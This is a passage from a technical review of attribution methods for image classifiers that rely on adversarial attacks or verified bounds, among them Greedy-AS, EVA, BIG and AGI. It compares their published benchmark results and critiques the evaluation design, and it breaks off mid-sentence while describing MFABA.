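Hsieh and colleagues prove that a pixel already at the replacement value can't affect a deletion or insertion score. Their slides for the paper use a handwritten 1 as an example. Turning part of the black background white would make it a 7, so the blackness of that area is part of the reason the network classifies the image as a 1. A test that replaces pixels with black counts the area as irrelevant. An attack can change a pixel in either direction from its original value, so it doesn't require choosing a replacement value.

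The ranking also depends on other choices, such as whether to enforce the valid pixel range. The three-pixel classifier from the first section has a margin of 3a + b + 0c. An attack that changes only a needs a perturbation of 0.67, one that changes only b needs 2, and changing only c never works. The definition allows values outside the valid range, so a ranks first. Enforcing the range puts b first, as it did for the unrestricted attack.

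### PGD gives only an upper bound

Finding the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks. Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with PGD, resetting the perturbation outside S to zero at each step, and use a binary search to find the lowest budget at which the attack succeeds. The result is only an upper bound on the minimum, because a better search might succeed at a budget where PGD failed.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how much an attack overestimates the smallest adversarial perturbation. They used a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, small enough for a program to prove that no smaller perturbation exists. Under the l-infinity norm, the true minimum was on average about 12 percent below the result of a strong gradient-based attack (not PGD). In many cases it was 30 or 40 percent below, because gradient descent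 had settled in a local minimum. For larger networks, the minimum is known only to lie between a lower and an upper bound. On MNIST, *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports proven lower bounds 1.5 to 5 times smaller than PGD's upper bound for networks with ordinary or adversarial training. Hsieh and colleagues say they use PGD because such proofs are slow and give loose bounds.

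*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) found that PGD misses more adversarial examples as the true minimum grows, so its error probably depends on which pixels the attack may use. The error could therefore affect a comparison of maps, whereas one that inflated every value equally would not. On the complementary criterion, the error also makes a map look better, because the score rises when PGD overlooks a perturbation. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results.

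### How Greedy-AS builds a ranking

The simplest way to find a good relevant set is to try each pixel in turn, keep the one that lowers Robustness-S_r most, and repeat. Hsieh and colleagues call this Greedy. It overlooks pixels that have an effect only in combination, so Greedy-AS (for "aggregation score") tests each pixel in the company of others:

1. Start with an empty relevant set.
2. Draw 5,000 random subsets of the pixels not yet chosen. Add each subset to the relevant set and estimate the smallest successful perturbation confined to the result.
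3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the size of this perturbation from which pixels the subset contains.
4. Move the 5 percent of pixels with the most negative weights into the relevant set.
5. Return to step 2 until the set is large enough. Pixels chosen earlier rank higher.

The method can instead optimise the complementary criterion by attacking the pixels outside the set and keeping those with the highest weights. The two objectives can produce different rankings, but the paper reports results for both under one name.

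With every possible subset in the regression, each weight is a Banzhaf value, a measure of a player's influence from the theory of cooperative games. For n pixels and a value v(S) for each set S,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This is the average change in v when pixel i joins a set, counting all sets equally. The regression returns the same number because each pixel is in exactly half of all subsets, and its presence is uncorrelated with that of every other pixel. Its weight is therefore the average of v over subsets with the pixel minus the average over subsets without it. Hsieh and colleagues cite an older theorem for this result. According to Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Banzhaf*, that theorem covers only functions that take the values 0 and 1 and never fall as the set grows. The size of a perturbation doesn't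 meet these conditions, but Liu and colleagues prove the general case, so the result still holds.

Sampling is a bigger problem. As Liu and colleagues note, recovering n weights takes at least n suitable subsets, even when the pixels don't interact. Five thousand subsets are enough for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, but not for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, where the regression would have to assign weights to blocks of pixels instead.

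### Two pixels that matter only together

Suppose a network changes its decision if pixel a rises by 3 and pixel b by 4, or if pixel c rises by 8. Changing a or b alone doesn't change the decision. The smallest successful perturbation confined to a and b has size 5, the square root of 3² + 4². If no perturbation of the chosen pixels works, the minimum size is infinite. A regression can't use infinite values, so the minimum is capped at 10 in this example.

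| Pixels the attack may alter | Smallest perturbation |
|---|---|
| None | 10 (limit) |
| a | 10 (limit) |
| b | 10 (limit) |
| c | 8 |
| a and b | 5 |
| a and c | 8 |
| b and c | 8 |
| a, b and c | 5 |

A greedy search tries single pixels first and picks c, the only one that has any effect alone. Adding a or b to c leaves the required perturbation at 8, although a and b together need only 5.

The four sets that contain pixel a average 7 and the four without it average 9, so its weight in Greedy-AS is −2. Pixel b also gets −2. The sets with pixel c average 7.25 and those without it average 8.75, so c gets −1.5. Greedy-AS therefore starts with a or b. If it starts with a, the regression in the next round covers only sets that include a, and the weights become −4 for b and −1 for c. It then picks b, which completes the best pair.

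This result depends on the arbitrary limit. With a limit of 12 instead of 10, the first-round weights are −2.5 for a and b and −3 for c, and Greedy-AS makes the same mistake as Greedy. This should rarely matter on real images, since a random subset of an image's hundreds of pixels contains about half of them, and an attack on half an image usually succeeds. But with subsets this large, the first round measures what a pixel adds when half the image is already open to attack, while the score concerns much smaller sets. Hsieh and colleagues give a related reason for working in rounds, which is that a single regression gives interactions with unimportant pixels the same weight as interactions with important ones.

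### How close plain gradients come

Hsieh and colleagues tested the rankings on a ResNet and 100 ImageNet photographs. In the table, SHAP estimates Shapley values from masked images, leave-one-out is a form of Occlusion, and the sparse counterfactual method searches once for a small change to only a few pixels.

| Method | Robustness-S_r (lower is better) | Complementary criterion (higher is better) |
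|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Gradient saliency | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Sparse counterfactual | 46.10 | 27.12 |
| IG | 46.28 | 26.01 |
| Expected Gradients | 48.82 | 26.88 |
| Random order | 56.11 | 17.98 |
| Leave-one-out | 58.46 | 22.29 |
| SHAP | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 158.01 | 21.56 |

Greedy-AS ranks first on both criteria, but on Robustness-S_r, gradient saliency, which uses a single gradient, achieves 87 percent of Greedy-AS's improvement over a random order. The difference between the two methods is not statistically significant in Hsieh and colleagues' t-test. The curves span 40 percentage points, so the scores correspond to average perturbations of about 1.10 and 1.14. That difference of about 3 percent is well below the attack error that Carlini and colleagues measured. On the complementary criterion, gradient saliency achieves only two thirds of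 the improvement, and the lead of Greedy-AS is statistically significant. The lead was also significant on both criteria on MNIST, where Greedy-AS scored 82.81 and 98.01 and gradient saliency scored 91.72 and 88.00.

Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that gradient saliency does well because it has no reference image. There is a more specific reason. On a linear classifier with margin f(x) and weights w, the smallest perturbation confined to S is

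$$\varepsilon_S = \frac{f(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2}}$$

In a linear model, for a relevant set of any given size, choosing the pixels with the largest weights minimizes the perturbation needed to change the prediction when the attack is confined to that set, and maximizes it when the attack is confined to the remaining pixels. Ranking pixels by the size of the margin's gradient is therefore optimal on both criteria, just as IG's ranking is optimal on deletion when the test uses the same reference image. Greedy-AS can improve on the gradient only through curvature, and perturbations this small may not reach far enough into the curved part of an ImageNet network for the gain to be large.

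Results for the simpler variants support the same conclusion. On ImageNet, plain Greedy scored 58.45 on Robustness-S_r, worse than a random order, and a single round of regression scored 47.07, worse than one gradient.

A random order also beat leave-one-out, SHAP and Meaningful Perturbation. Random pixels are unlikely to be more relevant to a photograph's class than those each method picked. More likely, scattered pixels let an attack reach every part of the picture, while a smooth mask like Meaningful Perturbation's confines the attack to one region. If so, Robustness-S_r penalises compact maps whether or not they are faithful, which is the opposite of the bias that Song and colleagues found in retraining tests.

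Greedy-AS is also slow. Hsieh and colleagues report that it takes 136 seconds to find the top 20 percent of a photograph's pixels, compared with 0.024 seconds for gradient saliency and 0.138 for IG. The 136 seconds looks too low, because four rounds of 5,000 subsets, with 100 PGD steps for each, require two million gradient computations, which would be nearly 15,000 a second on the only graphics card model they list. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) couldn't get the method to finish within hours until they lowered its default number of samples, and they gave up on using it for chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels.

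### Insertion, deletion and the choice of reference

Hsieh and colleagues concede that a method should be expected to do well on the criterion it was designed for, so they offer insertion and deletion as a fairer test. They replaced pixels with random values, which don't match any method's reference image. Their results are areas under curves of the raw class score over the first 45 percent of pixels, so they aren't comparable with the insertion and deletion scores in earlier sections.

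| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 183.66 | 219.52 |
| Expected Gradients | 150.81 | 244.88 |
| IG | 109.94 | 256.51 |
| Gradient saliency | 86.16 | 276.78 |
| Random order | 31.73 | 314.82 |
| SHAP | 28.06 | 143.27 |

Greedy-AS did well on insertion, scoring more than twice as high as gradient saliency, although the two scored nearly the same on Robustness-S_r. On deletion, it did not differ significantly from gradient saliency or IG in the t-tests, and it did clearly worse than SHAP.

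IG and SHAP used a reference of zero, so the random replacement values may have put them at a disadvantage. To find out, Hsieh and colleagues repeated the tests with five fixed values, from 0 (black on MNIST) to 1 (white). These are the insertion scores:

| Replacement value | MNIST: IG | MNIST: SHAP | MNIST: Greedy-AS | ImageNet: IG | ImageNet: SHAP | ImageNet: Greedy-AS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
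| 0 | 802.57 | 656.55 | 502.32 | 214.85 | 85.57 | 182.61 |
| 0.25 | 424.45 | 412.87 | 455.74 | 329.24 | 39.74 | 293.30 |
| 0.5 | 317.55 | 136.51 | 479.92 | 343.77 | 45.77 | 305.87 |
| 0.75 | 204.92 | 79.28 | 325.47 | 217.26 | 29.39 | 286.40 |
| 1 | 206.54 | 89.83 | 313.66 | 136.10 | 55.29 | 189.96 |

On MNIST, IG and SHAP did well only when the value used to replace removed pixels was close to their own reference value. Both easily beat Greedy-AS at 0 but were far behind it by 0.5. SHAP's deletion score went from 66.36 at 0, the best of all nine rankings, to 647.68 at 1, which was worse than the 495.91 for a random order. A test at only one value could therefore have shown IG to be much better or much worse than Greedy-AS, depending on the value chosen.

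The ImageNet results follow this pattern less closely. IG beat Greedy-AS on insertion at 0, 0.25 and 0.5, and did worse only at 0.75 and 1. This is possibly because the network's inputs are normalised, which makes zero stand for the average colour, a mid-grey. IG's "zero" reference may therefore have been closer to 0.5 than to black. SHAP scored poorly on insertion at every value, and worse than a random order at every value except 0.

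Hsieh and colleagues describe Greedy-AS as stable and among the top methods throughout. This is mostly fair on ImageNet, where it had the best deletion score at all four values from 0.25 upwards. But on MNIST with black replacement, it ranked sixth of nine on deletion, behind plain gradients. Its maps suggest that this is because it marks not only the white strokes of a digit but also parts of the black background where added white would make a different digit, and blackening those parts does nothing. IG with a black reference can't mark such areas. When Hsieh and colleagues restricted the attack to a chosen target class, the marked areas moved. For a 7, the map against "9" marked the upper left, where a stroke would close the loop, and the map against "2" marked the lower right, where a 2 has its base.

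### The circularity objection

Kiourti and colleagues object that using Robustness-S_r to compare Greedy-AS with other methods biases the result, because Greedy-AS optimises that score. The method and the score also use the same attack, PGD. Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues point out in *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) that if PGD finds no adversarial perturbation in a set of pixels, the set may only be hard for PGD. A ranking built with PGD will favour sets where PGD happens to work well, and a score computed with PGD will favour them too. Rahnama and Tseng ran a second attack on the pixels that a first attack had changed most, which had a similar weakness. Scoring the finished rankings with a different attack would remove this part of the problem, but Hsieh and colleagues didn't try it.

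Insertion and deletion scores support their ranking only to the extent that the scores are independent of the attack used to produce it. They argue that an adversarial perturbation is the worst case of any change, so pixels that hold the decision steady against an attack should also hold it steady when the other pixels are removed. If that were right, insertion would be nearly the same test as the attack. It isn't quite right, because an attack is the worst case only among changes of its own size, and covering half a photograph with random values is a much larger change. The insertion result therefore does count as independent evidence.

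The deletion result does little to support Greedy-AS. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP scored best by marking pixels that are easy to disrupt but have no meaning, a known weakness of deletion. This is plausible, because SHAP's maps are noisy and its insertion score is below that of a random order. But Greedy-AS searches for easily disrupted pixels by design, so the same objection applies to its own deletion score. The defence that its regions "may still be meaningful" is based on only a handful of pictures.

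Two further checks don't score a ranking by how well attacks succeed. When Hsieh and colleagues randomised the network's last layer, the new Greedy-AS ranking had a correlation of only 0.18 with the old one, compared with 0.30 for both gradient saliency and IG, so it depends on what that layer has learned. They also made small changes to MNIST images and measured how much of the top 20 percent of pixels changed in the worst case. The figure was 61 percent for Greedy-AS, 45 for gradient saliency, 38 for IG and 85 for a random order. They attribute this to the network's sensitivity, which a faithful map ought to reflect, and suggest smoothing the map or using a more robust network. Still, a nearly identical image could produce a rather different explanation.

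Kiourti and colleagues also found that Robustness-S_r differed substantially between well-trained and badly trained networks. They count this against the score because they wanted a measure of an attribution method's stability that didn't depend on the network. The objection matters less when ranking several maps of one network, but it rules out comparing scores between networks.

Greedy-AS's insertion advantage, the best answer to the charge of circularity, did not replicate when Fel and colleagues re-tested the method on ImageNet. Greedy-AS again had the best Robustness-S_r, but it had the lowest insertion score of the eleven methods.

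## Replacing the attack with verified bounds

An attack can fail even when an adversarial perturbation exists, so Fel and colleagues replaced the attack used by Greedy-AS with a calculation that covers every allowed perturbation at once. Their method, EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis), appeared at CVPR 2023.

### Bounding the output of a neuron

Bound propagation computes a range that is certain to contain a neuron's value for every image within a given distance of the original. It starts from the pixels' ranges and works through the network layer by layer. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the simplest form, interval bound propagation. A neuron's lower bound is calculated from the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. The upper bound uses the opposite ends.

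Suppose a network has two input pixels, p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, and one neuron, h = max(0, 2p − q − 0.5). The score for "dog" is h + 0.2 and the score for "cat" is 0.5h + 0.3. On the original image h is 0.4, so "dog" wins 0.6 to 0.5. If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, h has a minimum of 0.1, when p is 0.5 and q is 0.4, and a maximum of 0.7, when p is 0.7 and q is 0.2. The "dog" score therefore lies between 0.3 and 0.9, and the "cat" score between 0.35 and 0.65.

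Two evaluations of the neuron cover infinitely many images, but comparing the resulting ranges for "cat" and "dog" gives an overly pessimistic result. The "cat" score reaches 0.65 only when h is 0.7, and the "dog" score falls to 0.3 only when h is 0.1, so no single image produces both scores. Such bounds are never wrong, but they can be too wide to show whether the decision can change.

### From adversarial overlap to a map

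Adversarial overlap is the largest lead that any rival class c′ can gain over the predicted class c within a set B of allowed perturbations:

$$\mathrm{AO}(x, B) = \max_{\delta \in B,\; c' \neq c} \big[f_{c'}(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big]$$

This is the lowest margin an attack could reach, with the sign reversed. Fel and colleagues replace it with an upper bound, which subtracts the lowest possible score of the predicted class from the highest possible score of any rival. If the bound is zero or less, no perturbation in B can put a rival class ahead. A region's importance is the drop in the bound when the region u has to keep its original values and everything else may still change:

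$$\mathrm{EVA}(x, u) = \overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, B) - \overline{\mathrm{AO}}(x, B_u)$$

For the two-pixel network, the overlaps are as follows.

| Pixels that may change | Range of h | Exact overlap | Bound on the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| p only | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| q only | 0.3 to 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

EVA gives p a score of 0.30 and q a score of 0.15. With exact overlaps the scores would be 0.10 and 0.05, so the bounds triple both but keep their order. In the last row, no change to q alone can alter the decision, but the bound is still positive, so it doesn't prove this. Much of this looseness comes from bounding the two class scores separately. Bounding the difference between them, 0.1 − 0.5h, would give the exact overlap here.

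The importance score has no guarantee of its own, because it is the difference between two bounds that are each too high by an unknown amount. If fixing one region reduces that error more than fixing another does, the ranking can be wrong. This would not happen on a linear two-class classifier with exact bounds, where fixing a pixel lowers the overlap by the budget ε times the size of the pixel's weight in the margin. EVA would then rank pixels by the size of the margin's gradient.

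Fel and colleagues also prove that EVA's ranking is optimal for Robustness-S_r once the top-ranked pixels include every pixel that the closest adversarial perturbation alters. The proof assumes that the closest perturbation is unique, that ε equals its size, and that the overlap is exact. Because that perturbation is usually spread across the image, the guarantee applies only when the "relevant" set is nearly the whole image, and at that point every ranking scores about the same.

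### Sampling instead of bounds on ImageNet

In the experiments, Fel and colleagues scored the cells of a 12 by 12 grid instead of single pixels. This takes one bound for the full set of perturbations and one for each of the 144 cells, and the calculations can run in parallel. For VGG-16 on ImageNet, however, bound propagation through the whole network was impractical, so they used a hybrid:

1. Add random perturbations to the image and run each copy as far as the last layer but one, which has 4,096 neurons.
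2. Record the lowest and highest value of each neuron.
3. Treat these values as if they were true bounds, and propagate them through the rest of the network.

The second step loses the guarantee because random samples miss the extremes, probably by a wide margin. For a linear neuron with equal weights on all 150,528 inputs, a typical random perturbation moves the output only about 1/672 as far as the worst perturbation within the same size limit. After the split, verification also covers only the final layer of VGG-16. On ImageNet, EVA therefore mainly measures how a region affects the network's response to random noise.

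In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) object that hybrids such as EVA often do not preserve the mathematical properties of a formal explanation. Melanie Ducoffe co-wrote both the EVA and FAME papers.

### How EVA compares with gradients and Greedy-AS

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with ten other methods on MNIST, using a network of five fully connected layers, and on ImageNet, using VGG-16. They replaced deleted pixels with random values. Lower scores are better for deletion and Robustness-S_r, and higher scores are better for insertion. The times are for 100 ImageNet explanations.

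| Method | MNIST deletion | MNIST insertion | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | ImageNet Robustness-S_r | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.769 | 0.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.185 | 0.621 | 0.051 | 0.069 | 0.809 | 9.63 |
| IG | 0.209 | 0.615 | 0.058 | 0.052 | 0.813 | 8.39 |
| Grad-CAM++ | not applicable | not applicable | 0.074 | 0.285 | 0.800 | 0.19 |
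| RISE | 0.248 | 0.558 | 0.074 | 0.276 | 0.818 | 1,215 |
| Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.612 | 180,056 |
| EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.758 | 6,454 |

On MNIST, where the bounds are genuine, EVA's deletion score is less than half the next best. In an ablation in the supplement, Fel and colleagues estimated the overlap by random sampling alone. Deletion was still 0.101, but insertion fell to 0.621, slightly below gradient saliency. Most of the lead on deletion therefore comes from how the score is defined, while the lead on insertion depends on the verified bounds. On CIFAR-10, the sampled version did better than the verified one on mu-Fidelity (0.397 to 0.352) and Robustness-S_r (0.022 to 0.025), though it took about 15 times as long.

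The perturbations on MNIST are also large. Each pixel can change by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square. Such changes are closer to the deletion test's random replacements than to an ordinary attack, which may have helped EVA's scores.

EVA's results on ImageNet are weaker. Its deletion score is fifth of eleven, behind gradient saliency and IG. Its insertion score is the best, but only 0.004 ahead of Grad-CAM++. The five methods with the best insertion scores (EVA, Grad-CAM++, RISE, Occlusion and Grad-CAM) all produce coarse maps, and the methods that score individual pixels do worse. EVA's cells are nearly 19 pixels wide. Averaging gradient saliency over the same grid would show how much of the difference comes from coarseness, but the comparison doesn't include this control. Fel and colleagues also rank EVA second on mu-Fidelity,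 but it is third in their figures, with 0.048, behind RISE (0.154) and Grad-CAM++ (0.054).

The main table of *Don't Lie to Me* (2023) and its supplement both list 180,056 seconds for Greedy-AS, which is half an hour per image. EVA took about 65 seconds per image, over five times as long as RISE. On the small MNIST network, where every step takes little compute, EVA took 1.29 seconds for a batch of explanations, compared with 1.77 for IG and 335 for Greedy-AS.

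### Why Greedy-AS leads in one paper and trails in the other

In the ImageNet experiments of Hsieh and colleagues, Greedy-AS had more than twice the insertion score of gradient saliency, but here its score is well under half that of gradient saliency. Its lead over gradient saliency on Robustness-S_r also differs, at about 3 percent in the first paper and 20 percent in the second.

The two experiments differed in several settings. Hsieh and colleagues explained a ResNet, while Fel and colleagues explained a VGG-16. Fel and colleagues also ran Greedy-AS with 1,000 random subsets per round instead of 5,000, and added 10 percent of the pixels to the relevant set at a time instead of 5 percent. Using fewer subsets makes the regression weights noisier, and taking larger steps leaves fewer chances to account for the pixels already chosen.

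Fel and colleagues also changed the insertion test. They measured the class probability over the whole image, whereas Hsieh and colleagues had measured the raw class score over the first 45 percent of pixels. A raw score can rise steadily as scattered pixels return, while the probability may stay near zero until enough of the object is visible for its class to outscore hundreds of others. Using the probability would therefore favour compact regions over the scattered pixels of Greedy-AS.

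Both papers used random replacement values, but possibly on different scales. Fel and colleagues drew theirs from between 0 and 1, yet allowed ImageNet pixels to change by 5, which suggests that those pixel values ran into the hundreds. If so, the replacements were almost a single colour. Hsieh and colleagues had already shown that the choice of colour can change how the methods rank. Without an experiment that changes one setting at a time, we can't predict from either paper's insertion result how Greedy-AS would perform on a new network.

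### Tighter bounds and better scores

Fel and colleagues ran EVA on MNIST with four kinds of bound. Interval propagation passes a constant range from layer to layer. The "forward" method passes linear functions of the input, and the "backward" method, also known as CROWN, starts from the output and works back to the pixels. The fourth kind combines the other three. A lower average bound on the overlap is tighter, because the true value is the same in every row.

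| Bounds | Average overlap bound | Deletion | Insertion | Mu-Fidelity | Robustness-S_r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 4.58 | 0.148 | 0.588 | 0.222 | 0.077 |
| Forward | 2.66 | 0.150 | 0.580 | 0.209 | 0.078 |
| Backward | 2.36 | 0.115 | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.074 |
| Combined | 1.55 | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.428 | 0.069 |

The EVA paper concludes that tighter bounds give better scores and predicts that EVA will improve as verification methods do. The results for the combined version support this conclusion, but when forward bounds replaced interval bounds, the average bound fell by 42 percent and all four scores became slightly worse. A likely reason is that a uniform error, like the tripling in the two-pixel example, doesn't change the ranking, so how evenly the error is spread across regions may matter as much as its average size.

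EVA also scored lower on insertion than gradient saliency (0.633) when it used any of the three simpler bounds. Its advantage on insertion therefore depends on a combination of bounds that Fel and colleagues could use only on their smallest network.

### What later formal methods can handle

Most recent work in this area looks for a set of pixels instead of computing scores. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) defines a sufficient explanation as a set of pixels whose original values guarantee the same decision however the other pixels change within a budget. The set is minimal if removing any one pixel breaks the guarantee. To find one, a program starts with all pixels fixed and lets them vary one at a time, using a verifier after each step to check whether the decision is still guaranteed.

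A prediction can have more than one minimal explanation. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with three inputs in which the first input alone is a minimal explanation, and so are the second and third together. A proof that a set is sufficient therefore doesn't show that it is the only correct explanation.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) notes that leading verifiers now handle networks with millions of parameters, but an explanation for a single image requires many proofs. According to *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026), much of the literature therefore deals with simpler models, such as decision trees and linear models.

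De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a seven-layer network with 17 million parameters and 230,000 activation units, trained to be provably robust. Their algorithm, FaVeX, labels a pixel invariant if the verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the decision, counterfactual if the search finds a perturbation that does, and unknown if the verifier runs out of time. Older definitions put the unknown pixels into the explanation and held them fixed. FaVeX lets them keep changing, which makes it easier for the attack to succeed on later pixels.

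On three MNIST digits, computing an explanation under the older definition took four hours per image and returned 452 of the 784 pixels, all of them included because of a timeout. Computing one under the new definition took 74 minutes and returned 207 counterfactual and 249 unknown pixels on average, so almost a third of the image was still undecided. The search also uses PGD, which is sound here because a successful attack is itself a proof.

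FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, releases pixels in batches that a linear bound certifies together. They applied it to a small residual network for CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by 2 shades in 255. Exact methods timed out or ran out of memory. A single pass of FAME released only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeating the calculation on ever smaller sets of perturbations released 476 but took 32 minutes per image, and still left more than half the picture in the explanation. They report only 241 released pixels for the full procedure, which is puzzling because the added step can only release more.

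An explanation this large is hard to use, partly because it has to rule out every rival class. In *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026) instead let the user name one dangerous mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Their method, ViTaX, ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect that confusion, then finds the longest run from the top of the list that can change by ε without causing the mistake. This proves that the decision is resilient to those changes, whereas a map from an attack shows where the decision is fragile.

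Verification can also put guarantees on the attribution scores themselves, which EVA doesn't do. Boetius and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on SHAP values and tighten them until they meet. For an MNIST network and an 8 by 8 grid, they obtained exact values in 34 seconds, although the grid has 2^64 possible combinations of cells. This was feasible because the network's output was constant over many of them. The method failed to produce tight bounds for three tabular datasets with fewer than 60 features. The exact values hold only for the chosen reference input, here all zeros.

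The FAME and FaVeX results cover images only up to 32 by 32 pixels. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) covers ImageNet, with 12 attribution methods and five networks, but it certifies a different property, that a pixel's place in a smoothed map stays the same under small changes to the image. This stability does not by itself show that a map is faithful, since a map that always marked the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable.

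## Integrating gradients along an attack path

Integrated gradients (IG) usually uses a black reference image, so black pixels get a score of zero. Several methods still sum gradients as IG does, but use an adversarial example made from the image being explained as the reference. Their inventors argue that this removes an arbitrary choice, because the adversarial example follows from the image and the network.

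### A straight line to the nearest boundary

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, proposed Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG), which uses IG's formula unchanged, with the closest adversarial example as the reference x′. By completeness, the attributions add up to the difference in class score between the image and that adversarial example.

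Wang and colleagues motivate BIG with the case of a linear two-class classifier, where the gradient is perpendicular to the decision boundary. They regard that direction as the only faithful explanation. In a deep network, the image and the nearest part of the boundary often lie on different linear pieces, so gradient saliency can point towards a boundary that doesn't exist. The gradient at the closest adversarial example avoids this error, but used alone as an attribution map, it did no better than gradient saliency in their tests. BIG therefore combines the gradients of all the linear pieces along the line from the image to the adversarial example, weighting each gradient by the length of the line inside its piece.

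Wang and colleagues tested BIG on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs with human-drawn boxes. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the overlap between the box and the positively scored pixels was 0.38 for BIG, 0.34 for IG and 0.33 for gradient saliency. The share of the positive score inside the box was 0.54 for BIG, 0.50 for IG, 0.47 for gradient saliency and 0.55 for SmoothGrad. BIG had a clearer lead on a robust ResNet-50, where the share was 0.74, compared with 0.65 for IG and 0.62 for SmoothGrad. They reported no insertion or deletion scores.

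The most striking gap was in a measure that Wang and colleagues introduced, the positive share of all the scores inside the box. BIG scored 0.87 on the ordinary network and IG 0.51. But an attack tends to move each pixel in the direction that lowers the predicted class's score, so multiplying the gradient by the change from the attacked pixel back to the original tends to give a positive number wherever the pixel is. On a linear classifier, BIG with an l2 attack can't produce a negative score. Wang and colleagues concede that the choice of reference point may account for some of this result.

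Wang and colleagues give better evidence for one of their examples, a photograph of a black dog and a white dog. IG's scores for the two dogs depended on whether the reference was black or white. BIG marked the black dog as more important to the answer "Labrador retriever". When they removed the black dog, the answer changed to "English foxhound", but removing the white dog didn't change it.

### Curved paths towards several classes

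Pan, Li and Zhu (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, had already combined IG with attacks, but along the route that the attack takes. Their method, Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), works as follows:

1. Pick another class at random and start from the original image.
2. Move every pixel by a fixed step, up or down, in the direction that raises the probability of that class.
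3. Multiply each pixel's movement by the gradient of the original class's probability, and subtract the product from the pixel's running total.
4. Repeat until the network predicts the new class or the steps run out.
5. Do the same for other classes and add up the totals.

A pixel scores high if moving it towards the other classes lowers the original class's probability. Pan and colleagues justify summing over classes by noting that class probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of the original class's probability is the negative sum of the gradients of the others. They sampled 20 of ImageNet's 999 other classes.

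"Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration" (AGI) argues for a curved path that follows the gradient because this gives the shortest route through the features of the network's last hidden layer. The route is shortest only if the hidden layers preserve directions. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels and w is the desired direction in feature space, a gradient step moves the pixels along Jᵀw and the features along JJᵀw, which generally isn't parallel to w. AGI also uses only the sign of each gradient, which bends the path further. The paper's evidence for the curve is an example in which a straight path gave a sparser heat map.

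Pan and colleagues compared AGI with IG and gradient saliency on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Method | Inception-v3, insertion | Inception-v3, deletion | ResNet-152, insertion | ResNet-152, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.537 | 0.036 | 0.407 | 0.056 |
| IG | 0.294 | 0.032 | 0.262 | 0.030 |
| AGI, 1 class | 0.408 | 0.043 | 0.405 | 0.044 |
| AGI, 10 classes | 0.532 | 0.046 | 0.489 | 0.056 |
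| AGI, 20 classes | 0.561 | 0.048 | 0.503 | 0.060 |

With 20 classes, AGI had the best insertion score and the worst deletion score on both networks. Each increase in the number of classes raised the insertion score, while the deletion score stayed level or got worse. Averaging over more directions probably smooths the map, and smoother maps usually show this pattern. On Inception-v3, AGI beat a single gradient by only 0.024, although AGI took about 15 seconds per image on a GTX 1080 graphics card. Pan and colleagues say that searching the classes in parallel would cut this to less than a second.

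AGI can also show what separates the predicted class from one other class. For a photograph of a koala, the map against "toilet tissue" highlighted only the animal, while the map against "polecat" also highlighted the tree trunk. Pan and colleagues suggest that the network uses the trunk because polecats don't live in trees, but they didn't test this by removing the trunk.

Wang and colleagues object that AGI's path can twist or circle back, and that a straight line is simpler and works better. They ran BIG with PGD alone, so that both methods used the same kind of attack, and BIG still had the larger box overlap on the ordinary network (0.38 to 0.33). However, BIG looked for the nearest adversarial example of any class, while AGI moved towards 15 chosen classes, so the methods differed in their end points as well as their paths. Wang and colleagues also object that a curved path can treat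 interchangeable pixels differently. An arbitrary curve can, but a deterministic path that follows the gradient moves two interchangeable pixels together if they start at the same value. Zhuo and Ge (2024) proved this for a similar method in *IG²*.

### Reusing the attack's own gradients

An attack already computes a gradient at every step. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, use these gradients for the attribution map as well, so the map costs almost nothing beyond the attack. MFABA raises the loss step by step, without a chosen target class, and stops when the class changes. For each step, it averages the gradients at the two ends and multiplies the average by the pixel's movement:

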